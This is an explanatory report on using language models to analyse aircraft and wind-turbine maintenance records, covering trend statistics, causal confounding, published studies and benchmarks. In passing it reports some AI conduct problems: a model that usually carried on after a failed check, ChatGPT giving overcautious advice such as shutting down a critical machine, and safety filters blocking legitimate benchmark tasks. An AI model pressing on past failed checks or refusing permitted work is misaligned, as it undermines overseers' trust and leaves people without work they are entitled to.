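| Leaks in each year | Ratio | 95% interval | Chance of a split this uneven if the rate is steady |
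|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 9.1 | 39% |
| 40 and 60 | 1.5 | 0.99 to 2.3 | 6% |
| 400 and 600 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | under 0.1% |

Even the rise from 40 to 60 is small enough, though barely, that many analysts would attribute it to chance. If flying had also risen by half, a steady rate would predict exactly this split, with 60% of events in the second period (*p* = 0.6).

These figures assume that the leaks are independent. If five of the eight leaks in the second year came from one pump that mechanics repeatedly failed to fix, the airline had four separate faults that year, the same as the year before. Repeats like this make the true interval wider than the calculated one, so the analyst should group entries by aircraft and part before testing a trend. The calculated interval also leaves out the uncertainty from labelling errors.

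### Many comparisons at once

An analyst who tests a fault type for a change at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With 20 steady fault types, the expected number of false alarms is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. Testing the same 20 types in each of five fleets takes 100 tests and would produce about five false alarms.

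Asking a model for "any notable trends" has the same effect, except that nobody knows how many comparisons the answer is based on. The model may mention the two most striking changes and leave out the 98 unremarkable ones. With a table of labels, a program can test every fault type and report how many it tested.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each result must reach the 0.25 per cent level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent. After a year with 40 leaks, the next year would need about 73 for the increase to count as significant, compared with 61 for a single test. The stricter threshold will miss some real increases. For a dangerous fault, it may be better to keep the 5 per cent threshold and treat each alarm as a reason to inspect a few aircraft. The analyst can then test the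 suspected trend alone on next year's records, which were not used to find it.

### Time windows and wording

The choice of dates can also create a trend. Suppose the airline's quarterly leak counts over two years were 14, 11, 13, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. Each year has 44 leaks, but comparing the two fourth quarters shows a rise from 6 to 14, and comparing the first quarters shows a fall from 14 to 8. A model could report either comparison accurately and still give the wrong impression.

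The analyst should choose the time window before looking at the counts, preferably using whole years so that seasonal effects cancel out. The analysis should state any reason for starting at a particular date, such as a change of pump supplier. The latest months need particular care because late entries can make them look safer than they were.

Phrases such as "increasingly common" often leave out what increased. Suppose pump leaks made up 40 of 400 entries in the first year and 40 of 320 in the second. Their share rose from 10 to 12.5 per cent because mechanics recorded fewer other faults. "Increasingly common" would fit the share but not the count, and an engineer would probably take it to mean the count.

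A usable trend statement gives the counts, dates, exposure, interval and number of comparisons. An example is "Leak entries rose from 40 to 60 between the two calendar years, with 20,000 flight hours in each. The ratio is 1.5 (95 per cent interval 0.99 to 2.3), and this was the largest change among 20 fault types." A model can write such sentences if a program supplies the figures in a table, and a second program can then check every number in the text against that table.

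## Testing claims about causes

Suppose a careful count shows that aircraft with pump X have more pump failures per flight hour than aircraft with pump Y. The airline can use this pattern to predict where the next failure will occur. But before it replaces its X pumps, it needs to know whether the same aircraft would have fewer failures with Y. A count of records cannot settle this causal question on its own, because the records don't show what would have happened if those aircraft had flown the same hours with Y.

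Statisticians write the difference with the word "do", which marks something that a person sets instead of merely observing:

effect = E[failures | do(pump X)] − E[failures | do(pump Y)]

E stands for an average. The first term is the failure rate if the airline fitted pump X to every aircraft, and the second is the rate if it fitted pump Y to every aircraft. An analyst can estimate both from records only if the aircraft with X and those with Y are otherwise alike, or if the analyst can adjust for the differences. Assigning pumps at random would make the two groups alike, but airlines have reasons for fitting a particular pump to a particular aircraft.

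### Where a stated cause comes from

A cause given in a model's answer may come from the person who wrote the record, from an investigation, or from the model itself. A mechanic who writes "SEAL WORN, SUSPECT HEAT" has seen the seal but has probably not measured the temperature. ASRS analysts may phone a reporter for more detail, but Reynard wrote that they often could not establish cause and effect from a report, so they coded factors as "enabling" or "associated".

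An investigator's finding is much stronger evidence than a reporter's opinion because the investigator can examine the removed part and the flight recorder, but the finding can still be wrong. Reynard warned that accident investigators reason backwards from the outcome to a plausible chain of events, often with incomplete facts. Facts may be missing because the crew died or because survivors fear being sued. His doubts were mainly about human error, and a crack seen under a microscope is less open to dispute than a finding of inattention.

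A model can infer a cause that nobody recorded because one event came before another or two things often appear together. In a fluent summary, this inference can look the same as an investigator's finding. The analyst should therefore ask for the record number and exact words that support each cause, and label any cause that no record states as the model's inference.

### The Edinburgh wind-turbine study

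The wind-turbine study by Malyi and colleagues, cited earlier on disagreement between experts, is the closest published example of using a language model to explain a whole maintenance archive. The researchers used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse 10,926 logs from 25 onshore wind farms in Portugal. Two of them work at the University of Edinburgh and the third at Nadara, which supplied the logs.

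In the first task, the model sorted 1,065 logs about power converters, which condition a turbine's electrical output for the grid, into 15 failure modes. The most common, a breaker that tripped or would not close, accounted for about 20 per cent of the events, and the top eight modes accounted for about 80 per cent. The model produced these figures without using a program to count the logs, and the researchers call them estimates. Several modes are protective trips, which show that the converter shut itself down but not why.

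For the second task, which was about causes, the researchers gave the model all 92 logs, in date order, from the turbine with the highest rate of maintenance events. The model proposed 12 causal chains and rated its confidence in each. In one high-confidence chain, over several months, mechanics replaced a rotation monitor, then a circuit board that reads the generator's speed sensor, and finally the sensor itself. The model attributed these replacements to deterioration of the whole measuring system.

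That is plausible, but the same three entries would appear if only the sensor was faulty and the mechanics replaced the other parts first. Testing the removed monitor and board would distinguish the two explanations, because both parts would still work if only the sensor was faulty. The sequence could also be a coincidence. Ninety-two events form 4,186 pairs in which one comes before the other, so a model searching for plausible sequences is likely to find some even if no event caused another.

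The third task compared three wind farms. Farms 1 and 2 share a site but have different turbine models, while farms 2 and 3 have the same turbine model at different sites. The researchers hoped the first comparison would reveal problems with the turbines and the second, effects of the location. Faults in the yaw brakes, which hold a turbine facing the wind, were more common at farm 3 than at farm 2. The language model attributed this to farm 3's complex terrain, where changes in wind direction would make the brakes work harder.

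The prompt described each site and asked for explanations based on that description, so the model's choice of terrain is unsurprising. With only one farm in each location, a different repair crew or different recording habits could explain the difference equally well. The study's own evidence casts doubt on another explanation. The model listed iced-up wind sensors as distinctive of farm 1 and blamed the local fog, but farm 2 is at the same site and had no icing among its three listed patterns. Fog could still be part of the cause if the two turbine models have different sensors. Counting the icing entries at both farms would be the obvious next step.

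Malyi and colleagues did not check the causal chains or the explanations of site differences with engineers or against sensor data, so their description of the hypotheses as "expert-level" is untested. They say the hypotheses need expert validation and suggest comparing them with the turbines' alarm records. According to the models' audit of the data, logs often mentioned temperature or pressure without giving a value, so the archive lacks some of the evidence a check would need.

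The November 2026 version of the same group's *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* includes a partial validation. It used GPT-5.4 to label 16,316 maintenance records, and its first author checked 800 of them against the source text. He approved 88 per cent of the specific failure-mode titles but did not check the candidate causes listed with them. In one record, the mechanic wrote only that degraded brake pads had been replaced. The model's candidate cause was normal wear, accelerated by repeated braking and heat. That may well be right, but it comes from general engineering knowledge and similar records, not from anything the mechanic wrote.

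Some of the rejected titles named a cause that the evidence did not support. One title attributed a generator bearing's failure to rolling-contact fatigue. An alarm, and an improvement after the bearing was replaced, suggested that the bearing was defective, but did not show that fatigue was the cause. A fault can also start somewhere other than where mechanics notice it. The workflow filed oil found in a tray in the turbine's hub under "hub", although the oil may have come from the hydraulics that turn the blades.

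The group also reviewed 101 work orders labelled "Replace gearbox", because the number seemed high to the operator. Of these, 48 were main accounts of a replacement, 34 were further or possibly duplicate accounts, 9 described plans or suggestions, and 10 were administrative, related or unclear. Asking a model why this fleet needed 101 new gearboxes would therefore probably have rested on a false premise. The researchers say that establishing physical causes requires other sources, such as sensor data and alarm logs. Nobody appears to have published a check of the twelve causal chains from the earlier study.

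### A pump that looks worse because its aircraft are older

A count can be correct and still point to the wrong cause. Suppose an airline bought pump X for years and then changed to pump Y, so that most X pumps are on old aircraft and most Y pumps on new ones. The failures are as follows:

| Aircraft | Pump X | Pump Y | X per 1,000 hours | Y per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 in 40,000 hours | 22 in 10,000 hours | 2.0 | 2.2 |
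| New | 5 in 10,000 hours | 24 in 40,000 hours | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| All | 85 in 50,000 hours | 46 in 50,000 hours | 1.7 | 0.92 |

Overall, pump X fails 1.8 times as often as pump Y, yet X has the lower failure rate on both old and new aircraft. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because both kinds of pump fail more often on old aircraft, where X does 80 per cent of its flying and Y only 20 per cent. Age is a confounder, something that influences both which pump an aircraft has and how often the pump fails.

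To remove the effect of age, the analyst calculates each pump's rate as if it had flown the same mix of aircraft:

adjusted rate = rate on old aircraft × share of hours on old + rate on new aircraft × share of hours on new

Old and new aircraft each fly half of this airline's hours. The adjusted rate is therefore 2.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 for X, and 2.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.4 for Y.

A significance test would not have exposed the problem, because a split as uneven as 85 and 46 would occur only about once in a thousand times if the pumps had the same overall rate. When the analyst compares the pumps within each age group and combines the results, the ratio of X's rate to Y's is 0.89, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.6 to 1.4, so the remaining difference could be due to chance. The records give no reason to replace the X pumps, but they do not show that X is better either.

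Sometimes an analyst knows where each pump flies but does not have the failures divided by age. It is still possible to calculate how strong the effect of age would have to be. If the pumps were equally good and both failed *r* times as often on old aircraft as on new ones, age alone would produce this ratio between X and Y:

ratio = (0.8*r* + 0.2) / (0.2*r* + 0.8)

With *r* = 3, the ratio is 2.6/1.4, or 1.86, which accounts for the whole difference. An engineer can then judge whether old aircraft are likely to have three times the failure rate.

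Adjusting for everything in the records would also be a mistake. Suppose pump X sheds metal particles that clog a filter, and the clogged filter then makes the pump fail. An analyst who compared only aircraft with clean filters would leave out the failures that X causes. As a rough rule, the analyst should adjust for what was settled before the airline fitted the pump, such as the aircraft's age, but not for anything the pump may have changed.

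### More inspection and more recorded defects

Unequal inspection can also make a part look like the cause of a fault when it isn't. Suppose two fleets each have 40 cracked ducts, and each inspection finds half of the remaining cracks. Mechanics inspect fleet A once and find 20. They inspect fleet B twice, because the airline wants to monitor a new type of clamp on those aircraft, and find 20 and then 10. The log now shows 30 cracks for fleet B and 20 for fleet A, and a model reading it may wrongly attribute the difference to the new clamp.

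Comparing only the first inspection of each fleet gives the right answer, 20 cracks against 20. Another option is to compare defects that are noticeable without an inspection, such as a duct that bursts in flight. Dividing by the number of inspections does not solve the problem, because it gives 20 cracks per inspection for A and 15 for B, which makes the new clamp look better than the old one.

Planned work has a similar effect. The operator told the researchers that a campaign to upgrade the blades' aerodynamics had temporarily increased the number of related work orders in the wind-farm archive. A model given no information about the campaign could attribute the extra orders to blade damage.

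Maintenance records also omit most fault-free equipment, which can make unrelated faults seem connected. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pumps leak, 100 are noisy, and 10 have both faults, as expected if the faults are unrelated. The workshop receives only the 190 pumps with at least one fault. Of the 100 leaking pumps in its records, 10 per cent are noisy. The other 90 pumps are all noisy, because the workshop receives pumps that don't leak only if they are noisy. A model could correctly report that leaking pumps in these records are much less likely to be noisy, then produce a false explanation, such as that fluid quietens them. Statisticians call this error Berkson's paradox, and analysts can remove it by including the 810 fault-free pumps.

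### Plausible hazards and probable ones

Some systems are designed to propose causes. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* introduces HaGen, which builds hazard scenarios from ASRS reports. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as a diversion, and a language model proposes a set of contributing factors and a story that connects them. The system also shows the most similar real reports for comparison. In a second version, HaGen+, a search algorithm assembles the factors and the model writes only the story.

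The algorithm in HaGen+ scores each set of factors by how many of its parts have occurred before with the same outcome:

plausibility = δ₁/C(*p*, 1) + δ₂/C(*p*, 2) + … + δₚ/C(*p*, *p*)

Here *p* is the number of factors in the scenario, and C(*p*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of them. The symbol δₖ stands for the number of those combinations that appear with the outcome in at least one past report. Suppose a scenario combines icing, a failed pump and a misunderstood radio call, and ends in an emergency landing. If each factor has appeared with an emergency landing, two of the three pairs have, and all three together never have, the score is 3/3 + 2/3 + 0/1 = 1.67 out of a possible 3. (The paper also prints a shorter form of the formula as if it were equivalent, but that would give 0.71.)

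The researchers stress that the plausibility score does not measure probability. A combination that appears in one report counts as much as one that appears in 500, so the score cannot show which hazard is more likely. It also cannot show what causes an outcome. If 30 per cent of emergency landings and 30 per cent of all flights happen at night, darkness does not add to the risk, but "night" would still get the maximum score as a single factor. The same caution applies to a heavily weighted link in a knowledge graph. ASRS reports make both problems worse because they are a biased selection of events.

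The researchers tested whether the scenarios were realistic by measuring how closely each one resembled a real report from a held-out set of 1,993. On the contributing factors, HaGen did about as well as several evolutionary search methods and three methods that first estimated causal links from the data, and all of them beat random choice. The lack of a clear difference suggests that resemblance to past reports is a poor test of whether a proposed cause is right. For their next version, the researchers propose a score that includes causal knowledge.

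HaGen is still useful for listing hazards to consider, since experts may not think of every combination. The study used small models, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. HaGen's best setting produced invalid output 13 per cent of the time, a problem that HaGen+ removed. A current large model would probably write better and more convincing scenarios, but that would not make the hazards in them more likely.

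### How well models reason about causes

Early models readily inferred that one event caused another because it came first. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024), researchers trained Llama 2 models on statements about which of two events came first, then asked them whether one caused the other. All the models inferred a cause from the order more often than chance, and the larger models did so more often than the smaller ones, but further training fixed the error.

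Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested ten models on 15 kinds of statistical problem, including Simpson's paradox and Berkson's paradox. In the easiest version of a question, they named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it. In the hardest, they asked only whether a treatment affected an outcome, which is closer to what an engineer asks when a pump keeps failing. Models did substantially better in every category when they wrote code to analyse the data than when they answered directly from it.

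One of the study's examples suggests that manufacturers' names could bias a model's analysis. The researchers invented data on a drink's health effects and called the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, no better than chance. A model could similarly blame a pump because its maker has a bad reputation. An analyst can replace the makers' names with codes, or swap the names and run the analysis again. If the model still blames the same maker after the swap, its conclusion does not come from the data.

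Du and colleagues gave models real Dutch figures on research grants and asked whether the figures showed bias in favour of men. Every model tested drew the wrong conclusion, either by treating the raw difference in success rates as bias or by invoking Simpson's paradox. The paradox did not explain the difference, because women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields. A test that allowed for the number of fields found no evidence of bias in any of them. A model that can name a statistical problem can therefore still apply it where it does not belong.

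Those models are now old, and the best current ones do much better on well-described problems. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, generated artificial datasets with known causes, wrote a story around each and let models analyse the data with code. In one story, farmers irrigate when they receive a subsidy and the subsoil lets water through. Irrigation increases erosion, but the subsoil also affects erosion directly. Nobody has measured the subsoil, so a plain comparison of irrigated and unirrigated fields would mix its effect with that of irrigation.

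Some questions could not be answered from the data, and the correct response was to say so. These were among the questions marked simply right or wrong, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 96 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each scored 81 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 69 per cent, but its provider's safety filters blocked some of the tasks. There were only about 34 questions marked this way, and each model attempted them three times.

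A model could recognise the right approach and still give a poor estimate. GPT-5.5 matched Claude Opus 4.8 on the right-or-wrong questions, but its typical error on numerical answers was more than 2.5 times GPT-6 Astra's. An airline should therefore check the size of an estimated effect separately from the reasoning behind it.

GPT-6 Astra's score contrasts with its behavior in the industrial tests described earlier, where it usually carried on after a failed check. One likely reason is that Leban and colleagues gave the models an explicit option to answer that the effect could not be determined. They also stated in their stories what influenced what, and mentioned the factors that nobody had measured. A maintenance log does not record that old aircraft carry most of the X pumps, or that mechanics inspect one fleet twice as often as another, so the analyst has to supply such facts. A model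 that receives them may now handle them better than many engineers would.

### Checking a proposed cause

Testing a claim about a cause starts with considering other explanations. When pump leaks at the imaginary airline rose from 40 to 60, the model attributed the increase to heat hardening the seals, but a new contractor's overhauls might instead have left some shafts misaligned. A model is good at suggesting such alternatives, especially if the analyst asks for several and for the evidence that would distinguish them. The engineers should add what the records omit, such as changes in suppliers, procedures, inspections and routes.

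Each explanation should lead to different predictions. If two explanations predict the same thing, checking it will not help to choose between them.

| Check | If heat hardens the seals | If overhauls leave shafts misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Leaks rise in all pumps exposed to the heat | Leaks rise mainly in the contractor's pumps |
| Timing | Leaks follow the hot months | Leaks follow the fitting of overhauled pumps |
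| Physical mechanism | The bay gets hotter than the seal material can stand | A new seal wears out as fast as the last |
| Teardown | Seals are hard and cracked | Seals are worn on one side |
| Sensor data | High temperatures come before leaks | Vibration is higher in the contractor's pumps |

To form a comparison group, the analyst sorts the leaks by who overhauled the pumps. Suppose the aircraft that received the contractor's pumps flew 10,000 hours in each year, and their leaks rose from 20 to 38. The other aircraft flew the same hours in the same weather, and their leaks rose from 20 to 22. Heat should have affected both groups, so the comparison favours the contractor explanation. It is not conclusive, because the airline may have sent its worst pumps to the contractor. The counts are also small enough that a gap this large would appear by chance nearly one time in five, even if both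 groups had the same underlying rise.

Timing can rule out a cause but cannot prove one. If the leaks began in March and the first overhauled pump arrived in May, the contractor did not start them. However, a mechanic may record a leak weeks after it began, and some entries in the wind-turbine records showed the date of the paperwork rather than the repair. The analyst should use the date when someone first noticed the leak and find the last inspection at which the pump was dry.

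A proposed physical mechanism must be strong enough to produce the effect, as well as possible in principle. Heat hardens some seal materials, but it doesn't explain a hardened seal if the engine bay stayed well below the temperature at which that seal deteriorates. An investigator can settle this in an afternoon using the manufacturer's data. A language model can describe a convincing mechanism linking almost any two events, so its description should be given little weight until somebody quantifies the effect.

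Opening the pumps usually gives the best evidence because it doesn't depend on what people wrote. The engineers should also open some of the contractor's pumps that did not leak. If the seals in those pumps are also worn on one side, the wear may not explain the leaks. Sensor data can cover many more aircraft than a workshop can, but they are useful only if the aircraft recorded the right quantity before the leak began.

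The conclusion should state which of these checks the airline has made. For example, it could say, "Leaks rose from 20 to 38 in pumps overhauled by the new contractor and from 20 to 22 in the others. Five of six leaking seals were worn on one side, compared with none of six from pumps that did not leak. Misaligned shafts are the most likely cause, but we have not yet measured them."

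## Judging maintenance recommendations

Suppose the airline now asks a model what to do about the leaks, and the model recommends reopening all 200 of the contractor's pumps to realign their shafts. This is good advice only if misalignment causes the leaks, realignment stops them, the approved maintenance data permit the work, and the work does not introduce too many new faults.

An engineer can roughly estimate whether realigning the contractor's pumps is worthwhile. Leaks in these pumps had risen by 18, from 20 to 38. If there is an 80 per cent chance that misalignment caused the rise, and a 90 per cent chance that realignment would then reverse it, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. The airline can therefore expect to avoid about 13 leaks a year (72 per cent of 18). If mechanics cause a leak in 2 per cent of the pumps they reopen, the work adds 4 leaks and is still worthwhile.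 At 7 per cent, it would add 14, more than the 13 it is expected to prevent in the first year.

Mechanics sometimes introduce faults. For their MaintNet study, Kumar and colleagues put five sample problems in a prompt, and two of them concern tools left near an engine, including "TOOL LEFT ON CYLINDER #2".

Whether a recommended maintenance method is permitted should be looked up rather than estimated. A model may suggest a sealant that works well on other pumps but that the manual for the pump being repaired does not allow. US law (eCFR's *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)*) requires mechanics to use the methods in the manufacturer's current maintenance manual or instructions, or other methods acceptable to the FAA. Airlines can comply by following their own maintenance manuals, according to the FAA's *AC 120 77A*.

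A system can avoid inventing procedures by choosing only from approved tasks. Jo (2025), in *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search*, gave a model a technician's question and the titles of the 50 closest tasks in the manual. The model only ranked these titles and never read or wrote a procedure. In 197 searches by ten licensed technicians, the right task was among the first ten results 91 per cent of the time. However, the technicians wrote their searches by rephrasing a task's official title, so the test did not measure whether the system could find the right task for a fault.

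### Predicting what the mechanic did

The 2025 MaintNet study by Kumar and colleagues is the most direct test of models on aircraft maintenance actions. A model reads the problem field of a logbook entry and has to write the action. The researchers kept the 2,859 problems with a single recorded action and dropped the 736 with several, which simplified scoring but removed the problems where the choice of action was least obvious.

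They tested GPT-4o and six small open models with no examples (zero-shot) and with five examples in the prompt (few-shot). They also fine-tuned three of the small models, meaning that they trained them further on part of the log, and tested them on the rest. These are some of the results:

| Model | Setting | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no examples | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
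| GPT-4o | five examples | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | no examples | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | five examples | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-4B | no examples | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-4B | five examples | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | fine-tuned on 90% of the data | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

All four scores measure how closely the answer's wording resembles the recorded action, and 1 is a perfect match. ROUGE-1 is an F1 score for shared words:

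ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in record)

ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. BLEU uses the shares of the answer's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the record:

BLEU = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4) × penalty for short answers

BERTScore matches each word with the one closest in meaning in the other text, so it gives some credit for synonyms. It barely separates these models, since every result in the table falls between 0.85 and 0.89.

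Fine-tuning enabled a small model to beat GPT-4o, but part of the gain came from copying the log's style. One problem was a rocker arm and push rod, parts that work an engine valve, whose surfaces had galled (torn through friction). The mechanic wrote "REMOVED & REPLACED ROCKER ARM & PUSH ROD." The table compares three models' answers with an invented fourth that differs from the record by one word:

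| Answer | New parts? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: "REPLACED #1 CYLINDER EXHAUST ROCKER ARM AND PUSH ROD." | yes | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Gemma before fine-tuning: "# REPLACE CYLINDER ROCKER ARM AND PUSH ROD." | yes | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Gemma after fine-tuning: "# REPLACED CYLINDER ROCKER ARM & PUSH ROD." | yes | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Invented: "REMOVED & REINSTALLED ROCKER ARM & PUSH ROD." | no | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

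Gemma recommended the same repair before and after fine-tuning, but its BLEU score rose fivefold because it changed "REPLACE" to "REPLACED" and "AND" to "&". An invented answer that would put the damaged parts back in the engine equals the best model answer on both ROUGE scores and beats it on BLEU, with a score of (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5)^(1/4) = 0.59. Its BERTScore would probably be high too, because seven of its eight words match the reference exactly.

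A low text-overlap score is just as hard to interpret as a high one, because a mechanic can describe a correct repair in many ways. Overlap is useful for checking whether a model has learned to write like the log, but an engineer still has to read the answers to judge whether they are safe.

### Tests of maintenance knowledge and judgement

*Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT in the Automation of Maintenance Recommendations* (Lukens and Ali, 2023) tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on questions about industrial equipment. Both failed an exam for people who monitor machines remotely. ChatGPT scored 67 per cent and Bard 56 per cent, and the pass mark was 80. When asked about the bleed system of a gas turbine, which draws off compressed air, Bard answered with the printing sense of "bleed" and described how printers trim business cards.

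The researchers also asked ChatGPT, in three different wordings, about a sudden change in a turbine bearing's vibration. It gave lists of 7 to 10 generic steps, and only one list put safety measures first. Its advice was usually, but not always, too cautious. For example, it suggested shutting down a critical machine because a bearing was warmer than normal. Current models rarely make mistakes like Bard's, but it is still sensible to ask for a recommendation in several wordings and compare the answers.

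*CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance. Its seven tasks include translating technical terms, finding the faulty system, matching faults to manual entries and working out causes step by step. On nearly 8,000 multiple-choice questions, most models scored about 60 to 70 per cent. The best, a Qwen3 model, scored 69 per cent, and Claude Opus 4 scored 64.

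Models generally scored lower when they had to write their own answers. The same Qwen3 model had the highest scores, with 62 out of 100 on 202 open questions and 58 on 50 fault trees (diagrams that trace a fault back to its possible causes). Claude Opus 4 scored 45 and 36. The fault trees come from real Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 cases, so they are closer to a mechanic's work than an exam is, but 50 cases are too few to separate models with similar scores.

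Two of CAMB's other scores need careful interpretation. In the task of matching faults to manual entries, three quarters of the pairs are mismatches, so a program that always answered "no" would score about 75 per cent. Eight of the 13 models scored less than that. For translation, CAMB counted any answer with a BLEU score above 0.05 as correct. The invented "REINSTALLED" answer, which scored 0.59, would easily have passed such a test.

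CAMB mostly tests whether a model can recognise a fault, but *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it can choose what to do about one. The test covers industrial equipment, mainly the heating and cooling systems of large buildings. It turns 118 expert-written rules, such as one that raises an alert when a temperature stays too high, into 6,690 questions about which action fits the alert.

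Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 73.6 per cent, less than a point ahead of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nine human practitioners averaged 45 per cent on a sample of the questions. Leading models also correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that no practitioner got right, which is a fair reason to consult a model. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell to 59.8 per cent when there were ten options instead of the usual four, and it was below 35 per cent on pumps.

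The researchers then reversed the conditions, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added "None of the above" as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original action 63 per cent of the time. None of the eight models chose "None of the above" for more than 24 per cent of the questions. Some of these answers may be defensible, because a faulty sensor can read too low as well as too high, but the researchers checked by hand that the reversed questions were valid.

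Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are probably out of date, but the test is easy to repeat. An analyst can reverse the finding in the prompt, for example by changing "leaks rose after the overhauls" to "leaks fell after the overhauls". If the model still recommends realigning the shafts, its recommendation does not depend on the finding.

A system can also decline to answer. *Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance* (Dela Peña, Clariza and Aballiar-Vista, 2026) describes a simple text classifier, not a language model, trained to assign system codes to the FAA's service difficulty reports. Its first choice was right only 51 per cent of the time, so the system gives a set of possible codes, which contained the right one in 92 per cent of cases. It can also mark a report for human review. An uncertain recommendation could go to an engineer in the same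 way.

### Common actions and effective ones

Suppose dirty spark plugs cause 100 engine misfires at an airline. Mechanics clean the plugs in 80 cases, and the misfire returns in 32 (40 per cent). They replace the plugs in the other 20, and the misfire returns in 2 (10 per cent).

A model that always predicts "clean" will match the recorded action 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one that always predicts "replace". A benchmark based on recorded actions would therefore favour cleaning, although cleaning failed four times as often as replacement. To compare the actions, an analyst has to link each repair to the aircraft's later entries and check whether the defect returned within a fixed time, such as 100 flight hours.

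Replacement looks much better, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2 per cent of the time. But nobody assigned the repairs at random. Suppose mechanics save new plugs for recently overhauled engines, because engines awaiting overhaul burn oil and quickly dirty any plug:

| Engine | Defect returned after cleaning | Defect returned after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting overhaul | 30 of 60 | no cases |
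| Recently overhauled | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| All | 32 of 80 | 2 of 20 |

The two actions did equally well on overhauled engines. The records can't show whether new plugs would help engines awaiting overhaul, because no one tried them on those engines. An analyst can't make up for this missing data by adjusting the figures, unlike in the pump example, where both pumps flew on old and new aircraft.

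If the manual permits both actions, the airline can compare them by choosing between them at random for the next misfires. With about 32 cases of each, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 40 and 10 per cent. It should group the cases by the two engine types before assigning the repairs.

The recorded action may also depend on wording. In the *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, GPT-5.4's labels changed the verb or added detail to the recorded action in 8,611 of 16,316 records. The most common verb change was from "repair" to "replace", because the researchers count a new part as a replacement even if the log calls it a repair of the larger system. A comparison of repairs with replacements could therefore give different results depending on the convention used.

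Even a clearly recorded repair may not have fixed the fault. In one of CAMB's cases, a crew reported false echoes on the weather radar. Mechanics replaced the control panel and transceiver, then the antenna and its drive unit, and later cleaned some connectors. Nine days after the first report, they moved the transceiver to another aircraft and the fault followed it. The faulty transceiver was probably the one they had fitted on the first day. A model that learned from only the earlier entries could recommend any of the failed repairs.

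*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes a system that used two years of work orders for two chillers to predict the type of the next order from the current one. The actual next order was missing from the predicted list in 8.6 per cent of cases for one chiller and 14.7 per cent for the other. A workshop could use such a list for planning, such as stocking parts, but not to judge whether the work is worth doing.

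### Recommendations to look, change or relax

The evidence an airline needs depends on what happens if a recommendation is wrong. A recommendation may add an inspection, introduce a new part or procedure, or relax precautions by lengthening a maintenance interval or closing a concern.

| Recommendation | Example | If it is wrong | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | Inspect the contractor's pumps once | Wasted work and perhaps a few new faults | A credible hazard, even from a few records |
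| Change | Realign the shafts | Leaks continue, or the change causes a new fault | A tested cause, and signs that the action removes it |
| Relax | Inspect the pumps half as often | A fault may grow unseen | Measured wear over longer intervals, and the consequences of a missed fault |

Recommendations to relax maintenance arguably need the most evidence, because wrongly relaxing it tends to hide the evidence of the mistake. If an airline inspects a part too seldom, its mechanics record fewer defects, and a model analyzing the log may rate the part as more reliable than before. When an inspection is unnecessary, mechanics find nothing, and the airline can stop doing it.

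Alaska Airlines Flight 261, for example, crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after the threads of a nut in the MD-83's tail wore away. The nut and the long screw that turned in it, together called the jackscrew assembly, controlled the angle of the horizontal stabilizer, which helps keep the aircraft level. The airline had lengthened the intervals for greasing the assembly and checking its wear, with the FAA's approval.

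Soon after the Flight 261 crash, Alaska Airlines attributed its longer greasing interval to "demonstrated reliability", according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2003) gives insufficient greasing as the cause of the wear, and the longer intervals for greasing and for checking wear as contributing factors. The longer greasing interval made a missed or poor greasing more dangerous, and the longer checking interval left fewer chances to notice the wear. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reported that the board also found the FAA had repeatedly allowed these extensions without good reason.

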